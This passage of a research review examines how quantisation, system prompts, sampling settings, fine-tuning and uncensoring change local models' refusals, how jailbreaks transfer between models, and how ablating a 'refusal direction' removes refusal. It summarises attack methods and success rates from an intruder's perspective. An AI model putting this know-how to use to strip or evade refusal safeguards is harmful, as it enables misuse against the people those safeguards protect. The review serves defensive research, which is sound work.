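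Only the first two changes in Kaya's column are statistically significant. GPTQ made the model safer in one study and less safe in the other. The studies used different prompts and probably different GPTQ files, since GPTQ uses sample text to choose its rounded values. Kaya's attempt to convert Qwen2.5 3B with GPTQ produced a model too damaged to use.

Q4_K_M is a format for llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models locally. Kadadekar found that it changed refusal by less than 3 points in any of the six models, and Kaya found no significant change in either model tested. A model in this format probably refuses much as the original did, although Kaya warns that the study gives no way to predict which versions will change.

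The program running the model can also compress its KV cache, which stores intermediate results from the conversation so far. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, by Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, tested this on 11 models with 3.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Mistral 7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, while a standard measure of text prediction worsened by only 3%. No level of compression was safe for every model. Because compression is a setting in the program, two people with identical model files could get different refusals.

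### System prompts and chat templates

A system prompt consists of instructions that an application puts before the user's message. It might tell the model to act as a coding assistant or to decline dangerous requests. Such instructions could help the model distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or they could just make it more likely to refuse any request.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated these possibilities with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people make uncertain judgements. Let *H* be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and *F* the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Then

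d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A higher d′ means that the model separates harmful from harmless requests better. A lower c means that it is more willing to refuse in general.

They gave 13 models system prompts with eight different priorities, such as answering directly, refusing, or asking for clarification, and kept the users' requests the same. The average c was 0.553 with prompts that favoured answering and 0.302 with prompts that favoured refusing, and it was lower with the refusing prompts for all 13 models. The effects on d′ were smaller and less consistent. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, which is typical of the averages they report, lowering c from 0.553 to 0.302 would raise refusal of harmful requests from about 74% to 82% and needless refusals from about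 4% to 7%.

The results for closed models are much less certain than those for open-weight ones, because Gupta and Tanwisuth tested three closed models on only 28 to 30 requests each. But *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports the same side effect. A safety-minded system prompt raised gpt-oss-20b's refusal rate on harmless but sensitive questions from 4.7% to 11.7%.

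A system prompt written for a specific danger can have a much larger effect. The same paper tested harmful requests hidden by spreading the relevant information through a long text. With a system prompt instructing the model to consider what the pieces added up to, GPT-4.1's rate of safe responses rose from 20% to 76%. GPT-4.1 is a closed model and the prompt matched the attack, so an ordinary system prompt for a model on a home computer is unlikely to help this much.

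The system prompt reaches the model through the chat template, fixed formatting that marks where each message begins and ends. Models learn to refuse in conversations with this formatting, so leaving it out could weaken refusal. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) found that jailbreaks succeeded more often without the template on Llama 3.1 8B, but less often without it on Qwen3 4B. Two models are too few to show which result is typical.

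Templates can also contain safety instructions. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) reports that combining a safety-oriented template with a safety-oriented system prompt increased refusal of malicious requests by 12.5% on average, and that the models still answered every harmless request in the test. This is better than the gpt-oss result, perhaps because the harmless requests in this test were easier to recognise as harmless.

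It is unclear how much any of this would hinder an intruder. An application's system prompt applies only to requests sent through that application, and other software on the machine may be able to reach the model directly.

### Sampling settings

A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score, and the program running it uses the scores to pick one at random. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how random the choice is. If token *i* has the score *sᵢ*, its probability is

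P(i) = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

Suppose a reply can open in only two ways, with a refusal or with compliance, and the refusal scores 2 higher. At a temperature of 1, the model will start to comply about 12% of the time. At 0.3, it will do so about 0.1% of the time. At 0, it will always start with the refusal, because the program always takes the highest-scoring token.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that initialize the random choices). A judge sorted the replies into refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one verdict.

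Larsen then compared the five seeds at each temperature. At a temperature of 1, the verdict varied for 13% to 24% of requests. Even at 0, where the seed should make no difference, it varied for 5% to 12%. Larsen attributes this to tiny differences in how graphics processors do arithmetic and to inconsistency in the judge.

The models became less predictable at higher temperatures, but not more compliant overall. Full compliance was lowest (3.0%) at a temperature of 1, possibly because the replies were less coherent. Prasad and Pal similarly found that their measure of unstable decisions reached 53.0% in vulnerable models, though average attack success sometimes changed only modestly. They also found that combining a high temperature with low precision was usually no worse than the sum of their separate effects.

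This limits what an attacker can gain by repeating a request. The usual formula for repeated attempts assumes that they are independent, which is clearly wrong at a temperature of 0, where the second attempt will nearly always get the same answer as the first. Even at a temperature of 1, at least three-quarters of Larsen's requests received the same verdict all five times. The unstable requests, those for which fewer than 16 of the 20 replies agreed, were mostly borderline, especially requests for copyrighted text. Among requests about hacking, 22% were unstable. Larsen used plain requests, though, and a jailbreak might turn a request that the model always refuses into a borderline one.

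### Further training

People often fine-tune an open-weight model, training it a little more on examples of the work they want it to do. This can weaken refusal even when all the examples are harmless.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on two general question-and-answer datasets with all safety-related questions removed. They repeated each run with five random seeds and saved a copy of the model after each of five passes through the data. They then tested each copy on 440 harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. Harmful compliance rose substantially for every combination of model and dataset.

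The size of the increase depended partly on the random seed, so two owners who followed the same instructions could end up with noticeably different models. After four passes through the same data, two copies of Llama that differed only in their seeds complied with 73% and 82% of the harmful requests.

Fraser and colleagues also tested whether the loss of refusal came from fine-tuning itself or from the data. They had Llama answer the questions and then fine-tuned it on its own answers. This weakened refusal much less, and one version became safer after the first pass. Refusal seems to weaken when the new examples differ from what the model would have written.

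Other researchers have found the same problem in larger models. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that a single training pass through one of the same collections substantially increased harmful answers from Llama 3.1 8B and from Qwen2.5 models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, even without a jailbreak. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), fine-tuning on school mathematics problems substantially weakened refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, though less than training on harmful examples did. An owner who fine-tunes a model to tutor mathematics may not realize that it has also become easier to misuse.

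*DataShield* (2026) compared the internal activity of Llama 3 8B before and after harmless fine-tuning. Harmful and harmless requests still produced clearly different activity, but the activity associated with compliance had increased. The model apparently still detected harmful requests but had become more inclined to answer them. In signal detection terms, this looks more like a change in c than in d′, although the study didn't calculate either quantity.

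### Uncensored models

Some people use their access to a model's weights to train or edit out refusal, and they often share the result. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May 2026, mentions several legitimate uses for such models, including cybersecurity research, catching criminals and simulating terrorist attacks for the police. The developer of a popular tool for making these models compares them to search engines and objects to a handful of companies deciding what is acceptable. Ordinary users also get tired of needless refusals.

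These models are spreading quickly. The NPR report counts more than 6,000 of one type on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, up from about 600 in 2024. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original uncensored models there between January 2024 and early March 2026, plus 8,164 compressed copies. About 89 new originals appeared each month until November 2025, when a tool that automated the work came into wide use, and about 338 a month afterwards. Removing an original from the site does little, because other accounts have usually copied it already. The most common sizes are 3 billion to 8 billion parameters, which suit laptops.

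Two earlier studies reached similar totals by other methods. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 repositories by searching for words such as "uncensored". *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, or about 1.7%. All these counts involve some guesswork. 10a Labs used a language model to classify the repositories and didn't check its accuracy against human judgements, and Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", which doesn't necessarily mean that anyone had removed a model's refusals.

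It is much harder to tell how many people use them. Sokhansanj tracked 43.1 million downloads for the whole collection, not much more than the 38.4 million for a single popular Qwen model. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which would make about 179 million in total. That is hard to reconcile with Sokhansanj's figure, since their collection was only about a third larger. Downloads are also a poor measure of users, because one person may download the same model many times.

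10a Labs also found 1,643 public software projects that used or recommended an uncensored model. It classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. General-purpose chatbots were the largest group, at 37%. This suggests that many uncensored models are installed as part of another program, whose user may not have thought much about what the model refuses.

Uncensored models still refuse some requests. Sokhansanj sent 50 unsafe prompts, nearly all of them plain requests, to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied with 80.0% on average and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. The most compliant model answered nearly everything, but others still refused a fair number of requests. Compliance increased least on prompts about bias and stereotypes. The comparison is rough because most of the 20 modified models were not versions of the five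 unmodified ones.

There is less evidence about how much ability these models lose. Sokhansanj classed 2.6% of the modified models' responses as nonsense and another 0.6% as errors, while the unmodified models produced neither. That rules out widespread breakdown, but a model that still writes fluently may have become worse at programming. Sokhansanj cites other work showing that modified models perform about as well as unmodified ones on ordinary tasks, but didn't test this on these 20. That gap is significant for an intruder who needs working code.

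### Compared with differences between models

In most installations, the owner's choice of model probably still matters more than the settings. Gupta and Tanwisuth calculated how much of the variation each factor explained after setting aside the variation due to the other factors. The choice of model explained 94% of the variation in willingness to refuse, and the type of system prompt explained 29%. For the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, the figures were 91% and 8%. The percentages don't add up to 100% because each calculation leaves out what the other factors explain. The figures for model choice compare individual models, so they combine the effects of family, size and age.

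Sampling settings affect the average refusal rate even less. Larsen's four models refused between 78.5% and 92.5% of the same requests, a gap of 14 points, whereas temperature mainly affected which borderline requests they refused. The effect of quantisation is harder to compare with the gap between models. The 10-point change that Kaya measured in Llama is somewhat smaller than that gap, but Kaya used jailbreak prompts and Larsen used plain requests. Kadadekar's worst losses were several times larger, while Q4_K_M made almost no difference.

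Deliberately removing refusal can matter more than a model's family. The roughly 61-point difference between Sokhansanj's modified and unmodified models is more than four times the gap between Larsen's most and least cautious models. Harmless fine-tuning probably has the next largest effect, but the studies used different benchmarks and scales, so how its effect compares with the family differences is a guess.

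The evidence is strongest that harmless fine-tuning damages refusal, which several groups found in several model families, and that random sampling makes refusal unstable. Researchers have also measured the effects of system prompts and of particular 4-bit files well, but the results for one file are weak evidence about another. Three claims are still inferences: that quantisation harms small models more, that a missing chat template usually weakens refusal, and that uncensored models can still write working code. Apart from Prasad and Pal's work on precision and temperature, there is little evidence on how these changes combine, although a real installation may have all of them at once.

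If an intruder prepares for the developer's original model and the installed copy differs greatly from it, the copy is more likely to be easier to misuse than harder. System prompts and quantisation can make a copy stricter or more lenient, but further training usually makes it more lenient, and uncensoring is meant to.

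## Transfer experiments: does a jailbreak made on one model work on another?

An intruder with one prepared jailbreak needs it to work on a model they didn't make it for. Researchers have measured how often this happens since 2023, when one group reported that a single string of text could jailbreak many models. Later tests found that transfer was much less consistent. In a broad 2026 comparison, jailbreaks worked about half as often on new models as on the models they were made on, and some kinds hardly transferred at all.

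### The claim of universality

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a computer search to find suffixes, strings of mostly meaningless text added to the end of harmful requests. They called a suffix universal if it worked with many different requests, and they also tested how well it transferred to other models.

Two of their suffixes came from two sizes of Vicuna, an open-weight chatbot. For a third they added two models from another open-weight family, Guanaco. Each search used 25 harmful requests, and the researchers then tried the suffixes with 388 new ones. On several open-weight models outside the search, the success rate was close to 100%, though it was markedly lower on one called ChatGLM-6B. The results for closed models varied more:

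| Model | Plain request | Best of the three suffixes | At least one suffix works |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

The last column counts a request as answered if any of the three suffixes, or a longer one combining them, succeeded. The paper is famous for these figures, which assume an attacker who can keep trying. Trying several suffixes raised the success rate a great deal on GPT-3.5 but hardly at all on Claude 2. The attacker also had an advantage on PaLM-2, because the researchers took eight replies to each input and counted a success if any was harmful.

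These results are much stronger evidence that one suffix can work on many requests than that it can work on many models. A suffix developed on 25 requests worked on hundreds of others, but the same suffixes that usually succeeded against GPT-3.5 almost always failed against Claude 2. Zou and colleagues suggest that the suffixes worked on OpenAI's models because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers. If so, the source and target models were closely related, which an intruder facing an unknown model can't count on.

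### The 2024 retest

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the experiment on 13 open-weight models. They tested six models with preference training for safety, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers, and seven without it. The six were two each from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling families.

The researchers used the same search method and three of the same combinations of source models, and made three new suffixes on each combination. They measured how much a suffix added to the harm a model would do anyway:

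ΔASR = max(0, success rate with the suffix − success rate without it)

They judged the responses with Llama Guard, a language model that classifies content as safe or unsafe, instead of the keyword matching used in the 2023 study. They also made the test easier for the attacker in one way, by trying the suffixes on the same 25 requests used to find them.

The suffixes still transferred inconsistently. Some worked on MPT-7B and on Guanaco, but they often failed on OpenChat-3.5, which had no preference training for safety either. Transfer to the six preference-trained models was especially poor. For Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one of the Starling models, the average ΔASR was zero. Zou and colleagues had listed Llama 2 among the models their suffixes worked on.

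When Meade and colleagues repeated the original kind of test, using keyword matching and the earlier set of requests, they got results similar to the 2023 paper's on the four models they checked. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. So the 2023 results were real, but they depended on which models the researchers tested and how they counted successes. Meade and colleagues claim only that this search method doesn't reliably find suffixes that transfer to preference-trained models, not that no such suffixes exist.

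A model's refusal of plain requests did not predict how it would respond to the suffixes. Meade and colleagues took a Llama 2 model with no safety training and trained it on ordinary examples mixed with 2,000 safety examples. It then gave harmful answers to an average of 2.1% of plain requests across five test sets, which made it about as safe as some of the preference-trained models. But suffixes made on other models transferred to it well, and asking it a few dangerous questions would not have revealed this weakness.

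The retest covers only one method and models from 2023 and early 2024, so it provides little evidence about jailbreaks written in ordinary language or about the models people install now.

### Thirteen methods on newer models

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range of attacks in *SoK*, a structured review of jailbreak research. They used each of 13 published methods to prepare prompts on four source models: DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B. They then tried the prompts on three open-weight targets, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. The last two are small enough to run on many home computers.

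The 13 methods' average success rates on the target models ranged from 3.7% to 43.4%, with a mean of about 22%. In the paper's main results, the same methods had an average success rate of about 46% on the four source models, so a typical method lost about half of its success when the model changed.

This is moderately good news for the owner of an unknown model. Even the method that transferred best failed more often than it succeeded, at least with a single attempt per request. But 22% is far from zero, and the methods differ so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular attack. Xu and colleagues also report each method's transfer rate only as an average over all sources and targets. A rate of 30% could mean that the method worked 30% of the time on each target, or that it worked nearly always on one target and almost never on the other two. These possibilities are very different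 for an intruder who has one target and doesn't know which model it is.

### The transfer ratio

To separate strong attacks from transferable ones, Xu and colleagues calculate a transfer ratio. If α is a method's success rate on the source model and η is the success rate of the same prompts on the target, the ratio is

γ = η / α

A ratio of 1 means that a jailbreak was as successful on the second model as on the first, and 0.5 means that it was half as successful. Ten of the 13 methods had average ratios below 1, and six of those were below 0.5.

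The other three had average ratios above 1, the highest being 2.62. A ratio above 1 means that more prompts succeeded on the target than on the source, the model they were made on. This can happen because the ratio counts all the prompts, including those that failed on the source. If an attacker prepares 200 prompts, and 40 succeed on the source and 60 on the target, the ratio is 30% / 20% = 1.5, and at least 20 of the prompts that worked on the target had failed on the source.

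Xu and colleagues think this happens when the source model is more capable or more careful than the target. A prompt prepared against a strict model may fail on that model but still work on a lax one. They conclude that jailbreaks transfer better from strict models to lax ones than the other way round. If they are right, hiding which model is installed would give the least protection to owners whose models are easiest to jailbreak.

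### Testing the asymmetry

In the simplest account, each prompt has a strength *s*, each model has a threshold *t*, and a prompt succeeds whenever *s* > *t*. Transfer is then asymmetric, because a prompt that works on a strict model also works on every laxer one, while a prompt that works on a lax model may fail on a stricter one.

However, average ratios above 1 are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because a source model that is almost never jailbroken has a tiny α, and dividing by it gives a huge ratio that dominates the average. The table compares the reported averages for the three methods with the average success on the targets divided by the average success on the sources. The source rates come from the paper's main results.

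| Method | Average success on sources | Average success on targets | Second figure divided by first | Reported average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 43.9% | 22.9% | 0.52 | 1.32 |
| B | 39.0% | 28.4% | 0.73 | 1.34 |
| C | 26.1% | 11.4% | 0.44 | 2.62 |

By this calculation, all 13 methods, including these three, succeeded less often when moved to a new model. Method C succeeded only 2.5% of the time against Claude, or on about five of the test's 200 harmful goals. If its prompts had worked on the targets 11.4% of the time whichever model they were made on, the ratio for Claude alone would have been about 4.6 and the average over the four sources about 1.5. The average can therefore be above 1 even if prompts made on a strict model work no better than others.

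The reported average for method C is higher than 1.5, which suggests that its prompts from Claude transferred better than those from the other sources. But this inference depends on a few successes, and the paper's figures are too inconsistent to rely on. For method A, the paper reports a success rate on Claude of 26.5% in the main results but 5.0% in an appendix. The reported ratio of 1.32 is impossible with the higher figure.

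The ratio also compares success rates on two different models. A lax model complies with almost any prompt more often, so it is unsurprising that prompts do better on a lax target than on a strict source. Testing whether strict models produce better jailbreaks would require comparing prompts developed on strict and lax sources against the same target. Xu and colleagues could presumably make this comparison with their data, but they don't report it.

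Models also probably differ in more than how strict they are. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the strictest of the four source models on average, with a jailbreak success rate of 23.2% across all the methods, compared with 41.6% for Llama 3 8B. Yet three of the 13 methods succeeded more often against Claude than against Llama. A prompt that works on the stricter model may rely on a weakness that the less strict model doesn't have.

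The 2024 retest comes closer to a direct test of the explanation, and its results go against it. Meade and colleagues also made suffixes on the six preference-trained models, alone and in pairs, and these didn't transfer consistently to other models either, not even between the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. This isn't decisive, because many of the suffixes hardly worked on the models they were made on; on Llama 2 13B, the average ΔASR was only 4 points. But Xu and colleagues expect prompts that fail on a strict model to succeed on laxer ones, and these suffixes mostly failed on both.

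The asymmetry may still be real for jailbreaks written in ordinary language, which the retest didn't cover. This is a plausible guess with some indirect support.

### Why some jailbreaks are tied to their source

An optimised suffix is found by searching on particular models. It may work because of quirks in how those models process certain strings of characters, and there is no reason to expect another model to share them. A jailbreak that uses persuasion or a misleading context works through its meaning, so it could work on any model that understands the text and is trained to be helpful.

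*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that, among jailbreaks made on Vicuna, those in ordinary language transferred better than optimised strings to every target except GPT-3.5. It suggests that meaningful prompts exploit weaknesses shared by different models, since developers generally train on similar data. The GPT-3.5 exception is consistent with this explanation. Vicuna learned from the answers of a ChatGPT model close to GPT-3.5, so GPT-3.5 is about the only target on which one would expect strings that exploit quirks of Vicuna to work as well.

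Still, the kind of jailbreak only roughly predicts how well it transfers. Xu and colleagues tested four methods that rely on human-designed persuasion or disguise, and their average transfer rates ranged from 11% to 36%. The method with the highest rate, 43%, depends partly on a computer search. Xu and colleagues attribute its success to something very general about how language models continue a text, which is probably right.

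A jailbreak can also fail because the target isn't capable enough. One of the 13 methods succeeded about 40% of the time against the two largest source models and 14% to 21% of the time against the two small ones. On the three targets, all much smaller than DeepSeek-V3, its success rate was under 4%. This method exploits gaps in safety training by putting requests in an unusual form, which a small model may not understand. Such failures protect the owner just as well as safety alignment would. They also counteract the asymmetry, because strict models are often more capable.

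### Models with the same training

If models with nearly identical training could be broken by different jailbreaks, knowing a model's family or training data would be of little use to an attacker. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), who were unconnected with the Cisco study, tested whether this happens with 150 small models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. For each of 25 collections of training data, they used three models pretrained separately with different random seeds. They then made two versions of each of these 75 models, using the same safety training but with the examples in a different order.

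Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. The researchers recorded how often each model didn't refuse a given prompt, then correlated these rates between pairs of models, correcting for randomness in the replies.

| What the two models share | Correlation between their non-refusal rates | Chance that a reliable jailbreak is also reliable on the other | Strength retained by the best tenth of prompts |
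|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 0.984 | 75.0% | 99.4% |
| Only the same pretraining data | 0.811 | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 91.9% |

"Reliable" here means the model did not refuse in at least nine out of ten replies. The last column shows how often the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model worked on the other, relative to how often they worked on the first.

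Repeating the pretraining changed which prompts a model complied with much more than changing the data did. The data had little effect on which prompts worked, though it did affect how often a model complied overall. This suggests that some of a model's weaknesses arise by chance in a single training run, so an attacker couldn't predict them even with a complete description of how the developer made the model. Of 91 templates for disguising a request, the one that worked best on a model was also the best on a model from another run on the same data in only 27% of comparisons.

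These findings are worse for defenders than the title suggests. An intruder needs only a jailbreak that works on the target, even if it isn't the best one. The strongest prompts kept more than 90% of their strength on a model with different data and a different pretraining run. The correlation of 0.779 is high, so the models were mostly vulnerable to the same prompts. An intruder who doesn't know the model loses some reliability, since a jailbreak that nearly always worked on one model had only about a 59% chance of being equally reliable on another.

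But these 150 models were much more alike than the models on real computers. They all had the same architecture and at most 1 billion parameters. They also had the same safety training, except in one check that used different safety data and gave a similar result. Commercial developers' models differ in all of these respects, so jailbreaks probably transfer less well between them than the table suggests.

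The very close match between copies of the same pretrained model still matters, because many of the variants people download come from a few well-known releases. A jailbreak that works on the original release may well work on its variants. But Chang and colleagues changed only the order of the training examples, and didn't test whether the match holds after the more drastic retraining that hobbyists often do.

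### Strong prompts and similar models

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested 20 open-weight models from different developers. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and had between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. The 10,329 test prompts combined 33 public jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests. Each model answered each prompt 10 times, and a judge scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it contained.

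Here "source" means the model whose scores are used to make the prediction, because the prompts were not made on any of the 20 models. For each of the 380 ordered pairs, the researchers measured how well a prompt's average score on the source predicted whether it would succeed on the target. They used the probability that a prompt that succeeded on the target had scored higher on the source than one that failed on the target. A value of 0.5 would mean the source scores predicted success no better than chance.

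In Angell and colleagues' study, prompts that were strong on one model tended to succeed on others, and strength on the first model predicted success better when the two models represented text in similar ways. No highly similar pair showed poor transfer. Some dissimilar pairs also transferred well, so an unusual model isn't necessarily safe. The study averaged the two directions for each pair, so it can't show whether jailbreaks transfer better in one direction than the other. It counted a prompt as successful on the target model if the best of 10 answers scored at least 0.5, which assumes an attacker willing to try the prompt repeatedly.

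Angell and colleagues also trained some source models to imitate a target's answers to harmless questions. Jailbreaks made on the retrained models transferred better to that target. This is the most direct evidence that knowing the target helps an attacker, since an attacker must identify a target before training a model to imitate it.

*JailBound* (2026) covers more recent models, but it used prompts of its own design, so its results are harder to compare with those of the other studies. It took prompts prepared on one Qwen2.5 model and tested them on 14 other Qwen and Llama models, including five from the newer Qwen3.5 series. Average success rates ranged from 35.5% to 60.6% on the Qwen models and from 24.0% to 50.2% on the Llama models, so the prompts generally transferred better within the Qwen family, but not in every case. The two smallest Llama models, with 1 billion and 3 billion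 parameters, were both from the 3.2 series, but the success rate was 50.2% on one and 26.1% on the other.

### From a harmful reply to working code

Most of these transfer rates probably overstate how often jailbreaks produce useful harmful help. Chang and colleagues checked their automatic judge against human labels and found that it missed many refusals. Correcting for this lowered the average non-refusal rate from 52.8% to 27.8%. Even the corrected figure includes useless replies that weren't refusals. Angell and colleagues found that weaker judges exaggerated transfer for the same reason. Meade and colleagues checked whether replies were harmful but not whether they were relevant or helpful. Xu and colleagues were more careful, using two automatic judges and asking people to decide when the judges disagreed.

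All of these studies used general collections of harmful requests, on subjects from weapons to harassment, and none reports a separate transfer rate for malicious code. The intruder's software needs code that runs without a person to fix mistakes, so the attacker's chances are probably lower than these transfer rates suggest.

These results may also understate how much help an attacker could get from a model. Much of the code in the Oak Ridge demonstration was routine, and a model that resists every transferred jailbreak might still write that routine code on request.

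## Studies of model internals: why weaknesses are shared

A jailbreak made on one model can work on another, even though developers train their models separately. To find out why, researchers have studied the numbers a model computes while it reads a request. In many chat models, these numbers differ measurably between harmful and harmless requests, and successful jailbreak suffixes tend to shrink the difference. Models that represent text in similar ways also tend to share weaknesses. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and their explanations lead to different predictions about a model from an unfamiliar family.

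### Activations and the refusal direction

A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each token, every layer passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. In Llama 3.1 8B, the list has 4,096 numbers. A model's parameters stay the same from one request to the next, but its activations depend on the input text. Researchers can treat each list as the coordinates of a point, so every request has a position in a space with thousands of dimensions.

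Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used these positions to define the refusal direction. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

r = (average for harmful requests) − (average for harmless requests)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has only two activations. Two harmful requests produce (4, 5) and (6, 3), which average (5, 4). Two harmless ones produce (0, 2) and (2, 0), which average (1, 1). The refusal direction is then

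r = (5, 4) − (1, 1) = (4, 3)

This is an arrow of length 5 that points from the harmless average to the harmful one. Dividing it by its length gives u = (0.8, 0.6). For any request with activations a, the dot product a · u measures how far the request lies in the arrow's direction. The harmful average scores 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4, and the harmless average scores 1.4.

This shows only that the model reacts differently to the two kinds of request. To test whether the difference controls refusal, Arditi and colleagues altered the activations of 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Removing the refusal direction made the models refuse far fewer of 100 harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, with the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

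Removing the direction didn't always work so well. On another set of 159 harmful requests, the altered Llama 2 70B had an attack success rate of 62.9% without its default system prompt and 4.4% with it. The system prompt made little difference to Qwen 7B (74.8% without it, 79.2% with it). Llama 2's system prompt contains explicit safety instructions, but Arditi and colleagues found that its wording didn't fully explain the gap. So something besides this direction could still stop a harmful answer, at least in Llama 2.

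### What makes a suffix transfer

In a preliminary analysis, Arditi and colleagues also found that adversarial suffixes like those of Zou and colleagues suppress the refusal direction. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied this on a much larger scale. For each of four models (Qwen2.5 3B, Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B), they made 10,000 suffixes, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests. They then tested each suffix on the 99 requests it was not made for, which gave 990,000 combinations per model.

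Most of this work therefore concerns transfer between requests on the same model, not between models. Ball and colleagues related success to three quantities. To illustrate them with the two-number example, suppose a harmful request produces activations a = (6, 2), and the same request with a suffix produces a′ = (3, 1).

| Quantity | How to calculate it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly the request alone activates the refusal direction | a · u | 6 |
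| How far the suffix pushes away from refusal | a · u − a′ · u | 6 − 3 = 3 |
| How far the suffix shifts activity sideways | Length of the movement at right angles to u | 1 |

The suffix moved the point by (−3, −1). Of that movement, (−2.4, −1.8) runs backwards along the refusal direction and has length 3. The remaining (−0.6, 0.8) is perpendicular to that direction and has length 1. With the suffix, the request scores 3, closer to the harmless average of 1.4 than to the harmful average of 6.4.

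Ball and colleagues put all three quantities into one logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how the chance of a yes-or-no outcome depends on several factors. They measured each quantity in standard deviations so that the coefficients would be comparable:

| Quantity | Qwen2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation by the request alone | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 |
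| Push away from refusal | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Sideways shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

All of these coefficients are statistically significant except the −0.18. A coefficient of *b* means that one extra standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by e^b, with the other quantities at their averages. For the push, the odds are multiplied by about 2.9 on Llama 3.2 and 21 on Qwen, which would raise a 10% chance of success to about 24% and 70% respectively. The push had the largest effect on every model except Vicuna, where success depended more on how strongly the request alone activated the refusal direction. The sideways shift had a smaller effect, and its sign differed between models.

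A suffix's success on a new request depended much less on how similar in meaning that request was to the one the suffix was made for. Ball and colleagues measured this similarity in two ways, with the model's own activations and with a separate program that compares sentences. The coefficients ranged from 0.04 to 0.65, so even the largest only about doubled the odds of success. Similarity in meaning explained at most 4.8% of the variation in success, while the regressions with the three geometric quantities explained between 19% and 69%.

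These strong correlations describe how a successful suffix works inside a model, but they don't explain why the same suffix should work that way in two different models. If the refusal direction controls refusal, a suffix that sharply reduces activity along it will almost inevitably increase compliance. Ball and colleagues also tested whether the relationship is causal and found small effects in the expected direction. An intruder who doesn't know the model couldn't use these quantities to pick a suffix in advance, because measuring them requires access to the target's activations.

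Ball and colleagues tested transfer between models on just one pair. When they used suffixes made on Llama 3.2 against Qwen, the push again predicted success, with a coefficient of 1.34. So few suffixes made on Qwen worked on Llama 3.2 that no effect was statistically significant. This is the asymmetry that Xu and colleagues had proposed, in which jailbreaks transfer more easily from a strict model to a lax one. But Qwen was also the easiest of the four models to jailbreak with suffixes made on itself, so the result could simply mean that many suffixes work on Qwen, whichever model they were made on.

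### Is refusal really one direction?

Several recent studies suggest that refusal does not depend on a single direction in every model. If it did, shared weaknesses would be less surprising, because every jailbreak would have the same thing to suppress.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Some kinds concerned safety, such as refusing hate speech or help with crimes, and others concerned requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs had a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, or an angle of roughly 53 to 66 degrees, so the directions were clearly different.

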